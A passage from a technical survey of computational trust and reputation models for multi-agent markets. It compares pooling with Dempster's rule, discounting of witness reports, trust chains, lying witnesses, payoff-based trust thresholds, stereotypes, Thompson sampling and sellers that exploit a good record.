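| not-T (0.167) | conflict: 0.111 | not-T: 0.028 | not-T: 0.028 |
| Undecided (0.167) | T: 0.111 | not-T: 0.028 | undecided: 0.028 |

The products for T add up to 0.667, those for not-T to 0.083, and those for conflict to 0.222. The rule then discards the conflict and divides everything else by the remaining 0.778, so that the masses sum to 1 again. In symbols, with K for the conflict b₁d₂ + d₁b₂,

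b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K)

d = (d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

The result is b = 0.857, d = 0.107 and u = 0.036, with an E of 0.875. Each witness saw one deal in five fail, but the trustor expects one in eight to fail. This expected failure rate drops further as more witnesses report the same record.

| Witnesses | b, pooling | E, pooling | b, Dempster's rule | E, Dempster's rule |
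|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.788 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.784 | 0.794 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

With ten witnesses, Dempster's rule makes the trustor practically certain of a seller who fails a fifth of the time.

The reason lies in the sums b + u and d + u, which measure how much of the total mass is compatible with T and with not-T. Under Dempster's rule, each new witness multiplies the ratio of these sums by its own ratio, which for the standard masses is (r + 2)/(s + 2). A witness with eight successes and two failures contributes a factor of 10/4, or 2.5, and ten such witnesses contribute 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. A Bayesian would update the odds on a fixed fact in the same way. Dempster's rule thus treats trustworthiness as one fixed fact about which every witness has evidence, and enough such evidence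 makes that fact nearly certain. Pooling instead estimates a success rate, so more evidence only makes the estimate of 80% more precise.

Dempster's rule therefore turns any steady majority of successes into near-certainty. Thirty witnesses who each report six successes and four failures also produce a belief above 0.999, while pooling their reports gives an E of 0.599.

The answer also depends on how the deals are divided among the witnesses. Sixteen successes and four failures give b = 0.727 if one witness saw them all, 0.857 if two witnesses saw half each, and 0.992 if twenty witnesses saw one each. Pooling gives 0.727 in all three cases.

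Yu and Singh combine witness reports with Dempster's rule, and their example shows the same effect. One witness puts a mass of 0.8 on T and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the other puts 0.9 on T and leaves 0.1 undecided. The combined mass on T is 0.98, higher than either witness's. But in their model these masses are shares of past responses, so the witnesses found 80% and 90% of responses good and the rest middling. If both witnesses saw the same number of responses, 85% of all the responses were good.

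### When each rule is right

Pooling witnesses' reports is right when they have all sampled the same success rate and mean the same thing by success. Hang, Wang and Singh (2008) state this assumption in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* and restrict their method to parties that cannot change their behaviour to exploit particular partners, such as a hotel that treats all guests alike. A seller who delivers to large customers and cheats small ones has a different success rate with each group, so the pooled reports do not give the correct rate for either.

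Dempster's rule suits a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a public key belongs to the person named on it. Each witness's masses must express evidence about that answer, and the standard conversion from counts does not produce such masses. If trustworthy sellers deliver 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30%, two reports, each of eight successes and two failures, bring the odds that a seller is trustworthy to about 18,000 to 1. Dempster's rule, applied to the standard masses, gives a ratio of only 6.25 to 1. The standard conversion is therefore poorly matched to Dempster's rule, whichever reading of T the designer chooses.

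A theorem in an undated manuscript, *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling*, helps explain the difference. If agents can behave in only two ways, for instance well 90% of the time or badly 90% of the time, a trustor can merge evidence consistently while storing a single trust value. With three or more possible behaviours, the trustor must also store some measure of how much evidence it has. A newcomer and a seller with fifty successes and fifty failures both have an E of 0.5, but one more success raises the newcomer's E to 0.667 and the seller's only to 0.505.

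When Dempster's rule combines trust scores, agreement between witnesses causes a larger error than conflict does, although critics of the rule usually concentrate on the conflict it discards. Wang (2009), in *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems*, repeats a well-known example from Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a tumour 0.01, while another gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The rule gives the tumour a probability of 1, even though both doctors thought it unlikely. Conflict distorts the result less when there are only two possibilities. If one witness reports eight successes and two failures and another reports the reverse, the rule discards 47% of the mass, but its result of (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) is close to the pooled opinion of (0.455, 0.455, 0.091).

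Both rules require independent evidence. Škorić and colleagues define independence by the observations, not by who reports them, so one witness's reports of Monday's and Tuesday's deals can be independent, but two witnesses' reports of the same deal are not. Suppose one witness's record of eight successes and two failures reaches the trustor by ten routes, and the trustor mistakes it for ten separate records. Pooling them raises E from 0.75 to 0.794 and cuts u from 0.167 to 0.020. The estimate stays reasonable because repetition cannot push it past the 80% success rate the witness observed, but the trustor believes it has ten times as much evidence as it has. Combining the same ten copies with Dempster's rule produces a belief above 0.999.

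### Discounting a doubtful witness

So far the trustor has taken every report at face value. Jøsang and Ismail weaken a report according to the trustor's opinion of the witness. If that opinion is (b(w), d(w), u(w)) and the witness reports (b, d, u) about the seller, the discounted opinion is

b′ = b(w) · b

d′ = b(w) · d

u′ = d(w) + u(w) + b(w) · u

A trustor's disbelief in a witness counts as uncertainty about the seller. A trustor who is sure that a witness lies therefore learns nothing from the witness's report, rather than concluding the opposite.

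Converting these masses to counts gives the equivalent formula for a witness with r(w) successes and s(w) failures:

r′ = 2 · r(w) · r / [(s(w) + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2 · r(w)]

The formula for the failures s′ is the same, except that s replaces the single r in the numerator. If the witness's own record is eight successes and two failures, the formula for successes simplifies to r′ = 4r/(n + 6), where n is the number of interactions in the report. A report of eight successes and two failures from this witness then shrinks to two successes and half a failure.

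Since n is at least as large as r, the fraction 4r/(n + 6) is always below 4, so no single report from this witness can add more than four successes, however long it is. A report of 100 successes adds about 3.8. But a report of one success adds 4/7, or about 0.57, so the same 100 successes sent one at a time add about 57.

| How the witness sends 100 successes | Successes added | b for the seller | E for the seller |
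|---|---|---|---|
| One report of 100 | 3.8 | 0.654 | 0.827 |
| Ten reports of 10 | 25 | 0.926 | 0.963 |
| A hundred reports of 1 | 57 | 0.966 | 0.983 |

In the last row, the trustor's belief in the seller is 0.966, although its belief in the witness is only 0.667 and everything it knows about the seller comes from that witness. If the witness is lying, all hundred reports are worthless. Discounting the reports separately and then pooling them treats the doubt about the witness as a hundred unrelated doubts, which largely average out. A dishonest witness can exploit this by splitting up its reports. A central server can prevent it by adding up each witness's reports about a seller before discounting them.

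The ceiling on a single report is 2·r(w)/(s(w) + 2), where r(w) and s(w) are the numbers of the witness's past successes and failures. For a witness with eighty successes and no failures, the ceiling is 80. Twenty failures would lower it to about 7.3.

Škorić and colleagues say the problem arises because pooling adds evidence while discounting multiplies opinions. In their example, Bob tests on Monday and again on Tuesday whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, and Alice only partly trusts him. If she discounts the two results separately and then pools them, her belief is 0.314 and her uncertainty 0.345. If Bob pools them before she discounts, her belief is 0.227 and her uncertainty 0.449, even though the experiments are the same. They also describe the ceiling for a witness with no failures, but an algebra error makes it a quarter of its true size. For a witness with ten successes and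 no failures, they would get 2.5 instead of the correct value of 10.

### Scaling the counts instead

The repair that Škorić and colleagues propose is to multiply the reported counts by a weight g between 0 and 1, which depends only on the trustor's opinion of the witness:

r′ = g · r and s′ = g · s

The choice of g is left open. It could be the trustor's belief in the witness, the square root of that belief, or the expected value b(w) + a·u(w), which gives even an unknown witness some weight. With g = b(w), the witness with eight successes and two failures has a weight of 0.667. Its 100 successes count as 66.7 whether it sends them in one report or in a hundred.

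Wang and Singh's group had arrived at the same form earlier. Wang and Singh, in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System* (2006), defined two operators, one called concatenation, for passing trust along a chain, and one called aggregation, for merging reports. Aggregation converts each opinion back to counts, adds them, and converts the total to an opinion again. Their first version of concatenation multiplied the reported belief by the trustor's belief in the witness, much as Jøsang's discounting does. Hang and colleagues replaced it with one that multiplies the reported counts:

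(r′, s′) = (b(w) · r, b(w) · s)

Hang and colleagues take b(w) from Wang and Singh's certainty measure, which is lower for mixed records. For a witness with eight successes and two failures, b(w) is about 0.42, so 100 reported successes count as about 42. The change also saves time because it avoids Wang and Singh's slow conversion from opinions to counts. Hang and colleagues measured an average of 0.12 milliseconds for the new concatenation and 133 milliseconds for the old one.

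Scaling solves the splitting problem but removes the ceiling, which offered some protection. A witness with one success and no failures has a belief of 1/3. If it invents 3,000 successes for a friend, scaling adds 1,000 of them to the friend's record, while the older rule would add less than one. Škorić and colleagues note that an indirect report close to full belief can overwhelm the trustor's own experience, even if the trustor hardly trusts its source, but they leave the study of attacks for later work. A designer who uses scaling would need a separate limit on each witness's total contribution.

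### Chains of witnesses

Sometimes the trustor doesn't know the witness either and has to rely on someone else's report about the witness. Suppose that the trustor has had eight good and two bad experiences with Ann's advice, Ann reports the same record for Ben's advice, and Ben reports 100 successes for a seller. With g = b(w), the weight of Ben's report depends on the order of calculation. If Ann first discounts Ben's report and the trustor then discounts the result, 0.667 × 0.667 × 100, or 44 successes, remain. If the trustor first discounts Ann's record of Ben, that record shrinks to 5.3 successes and 1.3 failures. This gives a belief of 0.615 in Ben, so 62 of the seller's successes remain.

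This example contradicts Wang's stated theorem that concatenation gives the same result in either order. Using Wang and Singh's certainty measure doesn't make the two orders agree, because that would require belief to grow in proportion to the counts, and belief cannot exceed 1. Škorić and colleagues accept that the results differ. Their method works outwards from the trustor when agents publish their first-hand opinions, and they note that the opposite order applies when agents only pass opinions to their neighbours.

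Several chains can also lead to the same witness. In an example from Hang and colleagues, one witness reports fifty successes and five failures, and another reports twenty successes. The trustor can reach the first witness by three paths with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the second by one path with a belief of 0.9. Weighting the reports by these beliefs and adding them gives 118 successes and ten failures. The witnesses saw only seventy successes and five failures, but the three weights for the first witness add up to 2, so its report is counted twice.

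To prevent this, Hang and colleagues add a selection operator that keeps only the path with the highest belief to each witness. In the example, this leaves 58 successes and four failures. They tested the operator on two networks of trust ratings by hiding one link at a time and predicting it from the others, but it did not improve the predictions. They think this is because people in these networks rate each other largely on impressions, so discarding paths loses more than it gains. Yu and Singh's earlier method ignores any referral to an agent it has already visited and follows chains of at most six links. Hang and colleagues object that it still treats chains as independent even when they share an intermediate agent.

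Subjective logic is stricter, requiring the trustor to write the whole network as a formula in which each link appears only once. This is impossible for some networks, including any with loops. The usual remedy is to delete links, which discards some of the evidence. With the scaling rule, Škorić and colleagues can keep every link. They first work out the trustor's overall opinion of each witness, then multiply that witness's first-hand counts by a single weight, never above 1. The intermediate opinions affect only the weights, so no deal is counted twice.

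Škorić and colleagues compared the rules on a small network in which the last witness reports ten successes and ninety failures. After the chain, Jøsang's discounting left 0.03 successes and 0.28 failures, while scaling left 4.2 and 37.5. When they raised the reported failures to 900, scaling left 4.2 successes and 375 failures. Jøsang's rule left 0.004 successes and 0.32 failures, so the extra failures mostly wiped out the successes. On data from the file-sharing program Tribler, with 10,364 users grouped into 200 clusters, the scaling calculation with g = b(w) settled after 47 rounds, while the calculation with Jøsang's rule had not settled after 1,000. These tests show that scaling is consistent and practical, but they can't show that its scores are accurate because, as Škorić and colleagues say, nobody knows the true answer to compare them with.

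### What follows if the witness may be lying

All these rules turn a doubtful report into a record of fewer successes and failures. Muller and Schweitzer (2013) prove in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains* that probability theory does not, in general, support that step.

In the model, each agent has a hidden integrity between 0 and 1, which is both the probability that it behaves well in a deal and the probability that it reports its history truthfully when asked. If it doesn't report truthfully, it invents a history according to some lying strategy. The trustor knows the witness only from past deals and wants to find the distribution of the seller's integrity given the witness's report.

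That distribution depends on how witnesses lie, so every formula must make an assumption about this. A liar who reverses the truth does far more harm than one who invents records close to it. The number of deals that witnesses could have had usually matters too. If a witness reports eight successes and two failures after only nine rounds, the report must be false.

The answer is simple if a liar reports the right number of deals but picks the number of successes at random, with every number equally likely. A false report then carries no information. The trustor's distribution is a mixture of the Beta distribution for the reported counts, weighted by the witness's expected success rate, and the uniform distribution, weighted by one minus that rate. For a witness with eight successes and two failures who reports 100 successes, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The seller's expected success rate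 is 0.75 × 0.990 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.868, and it cannot exceed 0.875 however many successes the witness reports.

Muller and Schweitzer prove that such a mixture is a Beta distribution only if the witness always lies or always tells the truth. Subjective logic represents every opinion as a Beta distribution, so its discounting cannot be exact under these assumptions. The same holds for the trust model TRAVOS. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes TRAVOS as learning from repeated interactions which witnesses are reliable.

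The difference matters most when the trustor later gains its own experience. Suppose it deals with this seller five times and every deal fails. A seller who really had 100 successes and no failures would almost never fail five times in a row, so the trustor should conclude that the report was false. In the mixture, nearly all the weight moves to the uniform part, and E falls to 1/7, or 0.143. Scaling with g = b(w) adds the five failures to 66.7 successes and gives an E of 0.919, while Jøsang's discounting gives 0.443. Both of these methods shorten the reported record, so they cannot represent the belief that the report is either entirely true or entirely worthless.

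To fix this, Muller and Schweitzer suggest storing a weighted sum of opinions instead of a single opinion. To merge two such sums, the trustor pools every opinion in the first with every opinion in the second and multiplies their weights. This works if the weights apply to the unscaled curves p^r (1 − p)^s. If they are probabilities, such as 0.75 and 0.25, the trustor must also multiply each product by a factor for how well the two records agree. Without that factor, the example above would give 0.744 instead of 0.143. The sums also grow quickly. Ten witnesses who may each be honest or lying can require 1,024 terms.

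*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* goes further and argues that no trust model in a very general class can both merge evidence and pass it along chains while staying consistent with someone's beliefs about how others behave. Its proof assumes, among other things, that a model's uncertainty score is highest when there is no evidence and never rises when evidence arrives. But some sets of doubtful reports cancel out and return the trustor's beliefs to where they started, even though the uncertainty score has fallen and cannot rise again. The theorem does not rule out Muller and Schweitzer's mixtures if the designer stops requiring such a score.

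### Good service and honest reporting

Discounting also needs an opinion of the witness, and it matters whether that opinion is about the witness's advice or its other conduct. Jøsang and Ismail's formula for opinions uses the trustor's opinion of the witness's advice, while their formula for counts uses the witness's ordinary reputation, which in a market comes from its deals. Muller and Schweitzer's model also links conduct to honesty, since one integrity value governs both.

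In the early 2000s, Sonja Buchegger and Jean-Yves Le Boudec objected to linking reliable service with honest reporting. They studied wireless networks in which devices forward messages for each other, and pointed out that a device can forward messages reliably and still lie about its neighbours. In a market, a seller has a motive to combine good service with false reports, because it reports on its competitors.

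Suppose a seller has completed fifty deals without a failure and falsely reports that a rival has failed twenty times. If the trustor discounts the report by the seller's service record, 13.9 of those failures count against the rival. If the trustor instead discounts it by a separate record of the seller's reports, of which one was accurate and nine were inaccurate, 0.16 of a failure counts.

In Buchegger and Le Boudec's system, the trustor keeps two Beta records for each of the other devices, one for its conduct and one for its reports. The trustor updates the second record by comparing each report with its own current estimate. If the two expected success rates differ by more than a set threshold, the report counts as a failure of the witness, and otherwise as a success. The trustor uses a report if the witness has a good record of honesty or if the difference is within the threshold, but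 gives it only a small weight compared with direct experience.

Other models also separate the two kinds of trust. Subjective logic distinguishes functional trust, in an agent's service, from referral trust, in its recommendations, and allows only referral trust to extend along a chain. Yu and Singh's agents keep separate estimates of each acquaintance's expertise and of its ability to refer them to others, but their 2002 method combines the witnesses' reports without discounting any. Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, acknowledge that this method does not fully protect against false ratings from malicious agents, and later simulations tested filters against such witnesses. Zhang and Cohen's model compares an adviser's ratings with the buyer's own and, as *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) describes,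 also counts how often the adviser has agreed with the majority.

A separate record is clearly better than reusing the service record, but it measures agreement, which is only indirect evidence of honesty. An honest witness can have had bad luck. If a seller delivers 80% of the time, about 6% of honest witnesses with five deals each will have seen two successes or fewer, and their reports will look like slander. The first witness to notice that a good seller has started cheating will also disagree with everyone else. Comparing reports with the majority fails when most witnesses lie together, and comparing them with the trustor's own experience requires the trustor to have some. A newcomer to the market, who depends most on witnesses, cannot yet check any of them.

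## How scores are used to decide whom to trust

A trust score estimates how a trustee will behave, but the trustor still has to decide whether to rely on it. The simplest rule is to fix a threshold and trust anyone whose score reaches it. Yu and Singh use the difference between belief and disbelief, and their trustor accepts a trustee if

b − d ≥ ρ

A trustor that has dealt with the trustee before applies the test only to its own experience. A trustor with no such experience applies it to the combined reports of witnesses. If nobody has dealt with the trustee, b and d are both 0, so the trustor can accept the trustee only if ρ is 0.

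The first case can give a lot of weight to very little experience. In Yu and Singh's model, a single good response produces a belief of 1, and from then on the trustor ignores its witnesses, however many there are. They also write that an agent should ask witnesses when it has not interacted "often enough" with a trustee, but they don't define "often enough".

With the standard masses and a base rate of 1/2, b − d equals 2E − 1, so a threshold of ρ = 0.4 is the same as requiring an expected success rate E of at least 0.7. The rule therefore makes no separate use of uncertainty. A newcomer and a seller with fifty successes and fifty failures both score 0, so a trustor that sets ρ to 0 to admit the newcomer also admits the seller.

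### What the trustor stands to gain and lose

A threshold should depend on the stakes. Suppose a successful deal brings a gain, a failed deal brings a loss, and refusing brings nothing. The expected payoff is

E · gain − (1 − E) · loss

This is zero or more when

E ≥ loss / (gain + loss)

If a buyer would gain 30 from a good deal and lose 70 on a bad one, the threshold for trusting a seller is 70/100, or 0.7. The seller with eight successes and two failures has an E of 0.75, which is above the threshold and gives the buyer an expected payoff of 5. The buyer would lose 20 on average with a newcomer, whose E is 0.5.

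Refusing to trust often has a payoff too. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) cite a more general formula for the threshold from Snijders and Keren, (S − B)/(G − B), where S is the payoff from not trusting, G the payoff if trust succeeds and B the payoff if it fails. With S at 0, this gives 0.7 again. If the buyer could instead gain 10 by getting the part from a completely reliable dealer, the threshold would rise to 0.8. Even the seller with eighty successes and twenty failures, whose E is 0.794, would then fall just below it.

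The formula also explains why someone might trust Jøsang's frayed rope in a real fire but not in a drill. In a fire, staying inside is almost as bad as falling, so S is close to B and the bar is close to 0. In a drill, the stairs are safe and the rope is hardly better, so the bar is close to 1.

Jøsang and Lo Presti, in *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust*, start from the same calculation but point out that people rarely stake everything they own on a deal just because its expected gain is positive. They therefore let the share of capital F that a trustor will risk depend on the probability of success p and on the gain per unit staked, G(s). Their illustrative formula is

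F = p^(λ/G(s))

where a larger λ means a more cautious trustor. Turned round, the formula gives the lowest probability of success that the trustor will accept for a given stake.

Suppose the buyer owns 1,000 and λ/G(s) is 10. Staking 70, or 7% of this capital, requires a p of at least 0.766. The seller with ten deals now falls short of this cut-off, while the seller with a hundred meets it. Jøsang and Lo Presti call the difference between p and the cut-off, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, "decision trust". It is −0.02 for the seller with ten deals and 0.12 for the seller with a hundred.

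The illustrative formula can set the cut-off too low. For a buyer who owns 10,000, the same stake is only 0.7% of capital, and the cut-off falls to 0.61. This is below the break-even bar of 0.7, so the buyer would accept deals that lose money on average. A designer who used the formula would also have to apply the break-even bar.

Jøsang and Lo Presti quote Falcone and Castelfranchi, who argue that a danger can be intolerable however unlikely it is and however large the possible reward. A cap on the stake would deal with such cases. The trustor can also go ahead but check the work. Manchala's 1998 scheme uses a grid of transaction cost against past record to determine when the trustor should verify every transaction and when it can skip the checks.

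The economist Oliver Williamson argued that trust adds nothing to models of economic exchange, because reliability, utility and risk already cover it. The expected-payoff rule supports his view, since it needs only a probability and some payoffs. Jøsang replies that trust systems are valuable because they collect and process the evidence used to estimate that probability, a task that economic models of risk do not address.

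### What the uncertainty mass adds

For a single deal, a trustor that maximises its expected payoff can ignore the uncertainty mass. *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) shows this for the trust model TRAVOS. The expected utility of a deal is E times the utility of success plus (1 − E) times the utility of failure, where E is the mean of the Beta distribution, so the distribution's width does not matter. A risk-averse trustor assigns different utilities to success and failure and therefore requires a higher E, but it requires the same E from sellers with short and long records.

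Uncertainty matters to a trustor that doubts its base rate. With a base rate of 1/2, E is b plus half of the undecided mass. A cautious trustor leaves out that half and compares b alone with the bar. The seller with ten deals then fails with a b of 0.667, while the seller with a hundred deals passes with 0.784. Because E approaches b as the base rate approaches 0, a deal that passes this test is worth making even if the trustor should have assumed that nearly everyone cheats.

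The cautious rule takes longer to accept good sellers. A seller who succeeds 80% of the time can pass the expected-payoff rule after five deals, with four successes and an E of 0.714. The same seller needs about fifteen deals to pass the cautious rule, with twelve successes and a b of 0.706.

The upper limit is b + u, which counts all of the undecided mass in the seller's favor. If b + u is below the threshold, the trustor can refuse regardless of the base rate. If the threshold lies between b and b + u, the trustor has a third possible answer, that it does not yet know enough to decide.

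| Trustee | b | E | b + u | Decision at a bar of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deals | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 | Seek more evidence |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | Seek more evidence |
| Hundred deals | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.804 | Accept |
| Evenly split | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.510 | Refuse |

The newcomer and the evenly split seller have the same E but get different decisions. A few good reports could make the newcomer acceptable, but they would make almost no difference to the other seller.

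In *The effect of reputation on trust decisions in inter-enterprise collaborations*, Ruohomaa (2012) designed a system in which companies automate routine decisions about partners and refer a case to a human when there is too little information or too much at stake. The company keeps monitoring a partner it has accepted, and can withdraw if the balance of risk and benefit gets worse.

The cautious rule protects the trustor less when records are long, because u shrinks faster than the spread of the Beta distribution. A seller with 705 successes in 1,000 deals has a b of 0.704 and passes, even though the chance that its true success rate is below 0.7 is more than one in three. The danger is slight, because the buyer loses very little per deal with a seller just below the break-even rate.

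### When to look for more evidence

Asking witnesses takes time and exposes the trustor to false reports, so TRAVOS consults them only when the trustor lacks confidence in its own estimate. It measures confidence as the probability, according to the Beta distribution f, that the true success rate lies within a margin ε of E:

confidence = ∫ f(p) dp, with p running from E − ε to E + ε

In Teacy's worked example, an agent is assembling a multimedia service and needs a provider of phone calls and a provider of web content. The margin is 0.2 and the required confidence is 0.95. The best phone provider has eighteen successes and five failures with this agent, which gives an E of 0.76 and a confidence of 0.98. Because the confidence is above 0.95, the agent hires the provider without asking other agents about it.

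The leading web provider has three successes and no failures. Its E is 0.8, but the confidence is only 0.87, so the agent asks three witnesses. One reports 15 successes and 46 failures, another reports four successes and one failure, and the third reports three successes. Pooling these reports gives an E of 0.32, so a rival provider with an E of 0.61 now ranks first.

However, the witness with the long negative report competes with the provider it criticises. TRAVOS can detect the problem by comparing the witness's earlier reports with what the agent later experienced. When those reports implied a success rate between 0.2 and 0.4, eleven of the agent's fifteen subsequent deals succeeded. The probability that the true rate in such cases lies in that range is only 0.005, and TRAVOS uses this as the weight of the new report. The other two witnesses get weights of 0.78 and 0.74.

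TRAVOS then moves each report's mean and standard deviation towards those of the uniform distribution, with larger shifts for reports with lower weights. After this correction, the witnesses' reports give an E of 0.74, even without the agent's own three good deals, and the original provider ranks first again.

TRAVOS's confidence depends on how much the evidence conflicts, but the standard u does not. With a margin of 0.2, TRAVOS's confidence is 0.97 for ten successes and no failures, 0.92 for eight successes and two failures, and 0.84 for five of each.

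The confidence measure does not account for the stakes. After five failures and no successes, confidence is 0.92, so a trustor that requires 0.95 would seek witnesses. If the trustor also requires a success rate of at least 0.7, this is wasted effort, because its own evidence leaves less than a 0.1% chance that the trustee's success rate is that high.

A better test is whether more evidence could change the decision, and how much that would be worth. Suppose the buyer starts from the uniform distribution and could learn a seller's exact success rate before deciding on the deal with a gain of 30 and a loss of 70. This knowledge would be worth an average of 4.5 per deal about the newcomer, 2.9 about the seller with ten deals and less than 0.05 about the seller with a hundred. For each deal it plans to make, the buyer should pay at most these amounts for witness reports.

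### How much to rely on one's own experience

Zhang and Cohen blend the buyer's own evidence with other people's. Their buyer computes a private reputation from its own ratings of a seller and a public reputation from the ratings of advisers, and combines them as

trust = w · private + (1 − w) · public

The weight w is the number of the buyer's own ratings divided by the number needed for a reliable estimate, capped at 1. Zhang and Cohen use the same scheme to judge advisers, using instead the number of ratings that buyer and adviser have in common. They count at most one pair of ratings per seller in each short time window, so an adviser cannot gain weight by flooding the system with ratings.

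The number needed comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which limits how likely it is that the average of m independent results, each between 0 and 1, lies far from its true mean. As Lim and colleagues state it, the average exceeds the mean by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2mε²). Allowing for errors in both directions doubles this limit. If the trustor will accept a probability δ of a larger error, it needs 2e^(−2mε²) to be no more than δ, which means

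m ≥ −(1/2ε²) ln(δ/2)

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so the formula gives 200 × 3.689, or 738 interactions. Lim and colleagues print 277, which is what the formula gives when δ is 0.5.

Few buyers will deal with one seller 738 times. The number is high because the bound holds for every possible success rate. The usual normal approximation gives about 385 interactions for a seller who succeeds half the time, and about 140 for one who succeeds 90% of the time.

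With a target of 738 deals, a buyer's first ten deals with a seller get a weight of 0.014. If the buyer accepts an error of 0.2, the target falls to 47 and the weight rises to 0.21. The weight therefore depends heavily on the chosen error, and *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* criticises the model for not specifying how to choose it. That paper proposes learning the weights from data.

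Another weakness is that w does not depend on how much public evidence there is. Suppose the buyer has had eight successes and two failures with a seller, and advisers report three successes and five failures, an E of 0.4. Even with the target of 47, the blended score is only 0.47, although the buyer has more evidence than all the advisers together. Pooling the counts gives 0.6. Yu and Singh's rule has the opposite problem, since it drops witness reports after a single interaction. Pooling avoids both problems when its assumptions hold.

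### Judging newcomers by resemblance

Witnesses cannot help if nobody has dealt with the trustee, but the trustor may still know something about similar agents. Jøsang's tutorial cites a 2001 study by Tadelis in which members inherit a starting reputation from their group. Zhou and colleagues' 2015 system also judges newcomers by their resemblance to a group.

*Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) presents a model of this kind called StereoTrust. The trustor sorts the agents it has dealt with into groups by features such as location or occupation, and derives a Beta distribution for each group from its own successes and failures with the members. It then estimates a stranger's trustworthiness from the groups the stranger belongs to. An agent can belong to several groups, and membership can be probabilistic.

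In one example, a computer in Tokyo needs a partner to store its backup data. Its records show that machines in Beijing and Hong Kong are online at the same hours as it is more often than machines in London and New York. It can therefore make a reasonable first choice without a record of any particular machine. A trustor with too little experience to form its own stereotypes can borrow them from established agents. If other agents' records of a group's members are available, an extended version of the method also divides the group into honest and dishonest subgroups and checks which one the stranger resembles more.

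A stereotype fits naturally into an opinion as the base rate a. Suppose a buyer has had 27 successes and three failures with sellers from a trade association. A new member starts with the opinion (0, 0, 1) and a base rate of about 0.9, so its E is also about 0.9. A trustor who decides by expected payoff with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the new member, but a cautious trustor would still refuse because b is 0. Adding the 30 deals to the new member's own record would be a mistake, because it would reduce u to 0.06 for a seller nobody has dealt with.

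The prior weight W determines how much evidence it takes to override the stereotype. With W = 2, a single failure lowers the newcomer's E from 0.9 to 0.6. That drop is reasonable if the association contains nine sellers who always deliver and one who never does, but much too harsh if every member delivers about 90% of the time. Teacy's second model, TRAVOS-C, learns from the data how strongly the behaviour of agents in a group is correlated, and relies on the group more when the correlation is stronger.

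Stereotypes work only as long as cheats can't easily copy the features they're based on. Liu and colleagues assume that third parties maintain most profiles, which makes them hard to forge, and they expect their model to discard easily forged features because these don't separate good agents from bad ones. This protects the trustor against features that cheats have already copied, but the model will keep using a feature that has been reliable so far until enough cheats adopt it. The trustor learns of the change only by losing money.

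A stereotype can also perpetuate itself. If a trustor refuses every member of a group with a poor record, it collects no further evidence about them, and an honest newcomer in that group cannot show that it is trustworthy.

### Giving unknown sellers a chance

The same problem arises without stereotypes when buyers always choose the highest score. Suppose a buyer can choose between the seller with eight successes and two failures, whose E is 0.75, and a newcomer whose E is 0.5. The known seller delivers 80% of the time and the newcomer 95%, but the buyer sees only the scores and picks the known seller. The newcomer's score can't change until the buyer tries the newcomer, which happens only if the known seller's future failures come to outnumber its future successes by seven. The chance of this ever happening is about 1 in 16,000, so the buyer will almost certainly never find out that the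 newcomer is more reliable.

One remedy is to rank sellers by b + u, which gives every newcomer the maximum score of 1. This leads buyers to try newcomers, but a newcomer whose first deal fails drops to 0.667 and may never be chosen again.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes it easier for a good seller to recover from an unlucky start. The buyer draws a random success rate from each seller's Beta distribution and deals with the seller whose draw is highest. Draws for a seller with a long record fall close to its mean, while a newcomer's can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Against the seller with ten deals, the newcomer has the higher draw 25% of the time. One success raises its chance to 42%, and one failure lowers it to 8%. The chance never reaches zero, so a seller that fails early can still be chosen again.

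Experimenting costs money. In the deal with a gain of 30 and a loss of 70, trying the newcomer has an expected payoff of −20, compared with 5 for the known seller. A buyer who expects to make many purchases may recover the difference by finding a seller who delivers 95% of the time, since each deal with that seller is worth 25 on average. A buyer who needs only one part bears the cost, while later buyers who see the result benefit. A trial order a tenth of the size reduces the expected loss to 2. The buyer can also combine sampling with the bar and make no deal if the highest draw is below 0.7.

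A method that gives newcomers a chance also helps whitewashers, who open new accounts to escape bad records. Under Thompson sampling, a seller with one success and five failures has less than a 1% chance of being chosen over the seller with ten deals. If it opens a new account, its chance rises to 25%.

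## What game theory says about agents that exploit a reputation

The Beta model assumes that a trustee succeeds at a fixed rate and that each interaction is independent of the others. This suits a machine that breaks down now and then, but a seller out for profit can choose each time whether to deliver. It can deliver while its reputation score is low and cheat once the score is high, in which case its past successes are a poor guide to the next deal.

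Economists distinguish adverse selection, where trustees differ in ability and the trustor has to find out which are capable, from moral hazard, where a trustee could deliver but would rather save the money or effort. Hazard and Singh (2009) point out in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* that Beta models usually assume a built-in probability of good behaviour, which leaves out moral hazard. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) complain that researchers often test trust systems on agents that cheat at random and seldom ask whether a motivated attacker could defeat the systems.

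### Spending a good record

Suppose a seller has 98 successes and no failures, so its E is 0.99, and buyers accept any seller with an E of at least 0.7. If the seller then cheats every buyer, its E after s failures is 99/(100 + s). This is still 0.702 after 41 failures, so the 42nd buyer also accepts, and that failure lowers E to 0.697, below the threshold. If a good deal gains a buyer 30 and a bad one loses 70, the 42 cheated buyers together lose exactly as much as the 98 earlier buyers gained.

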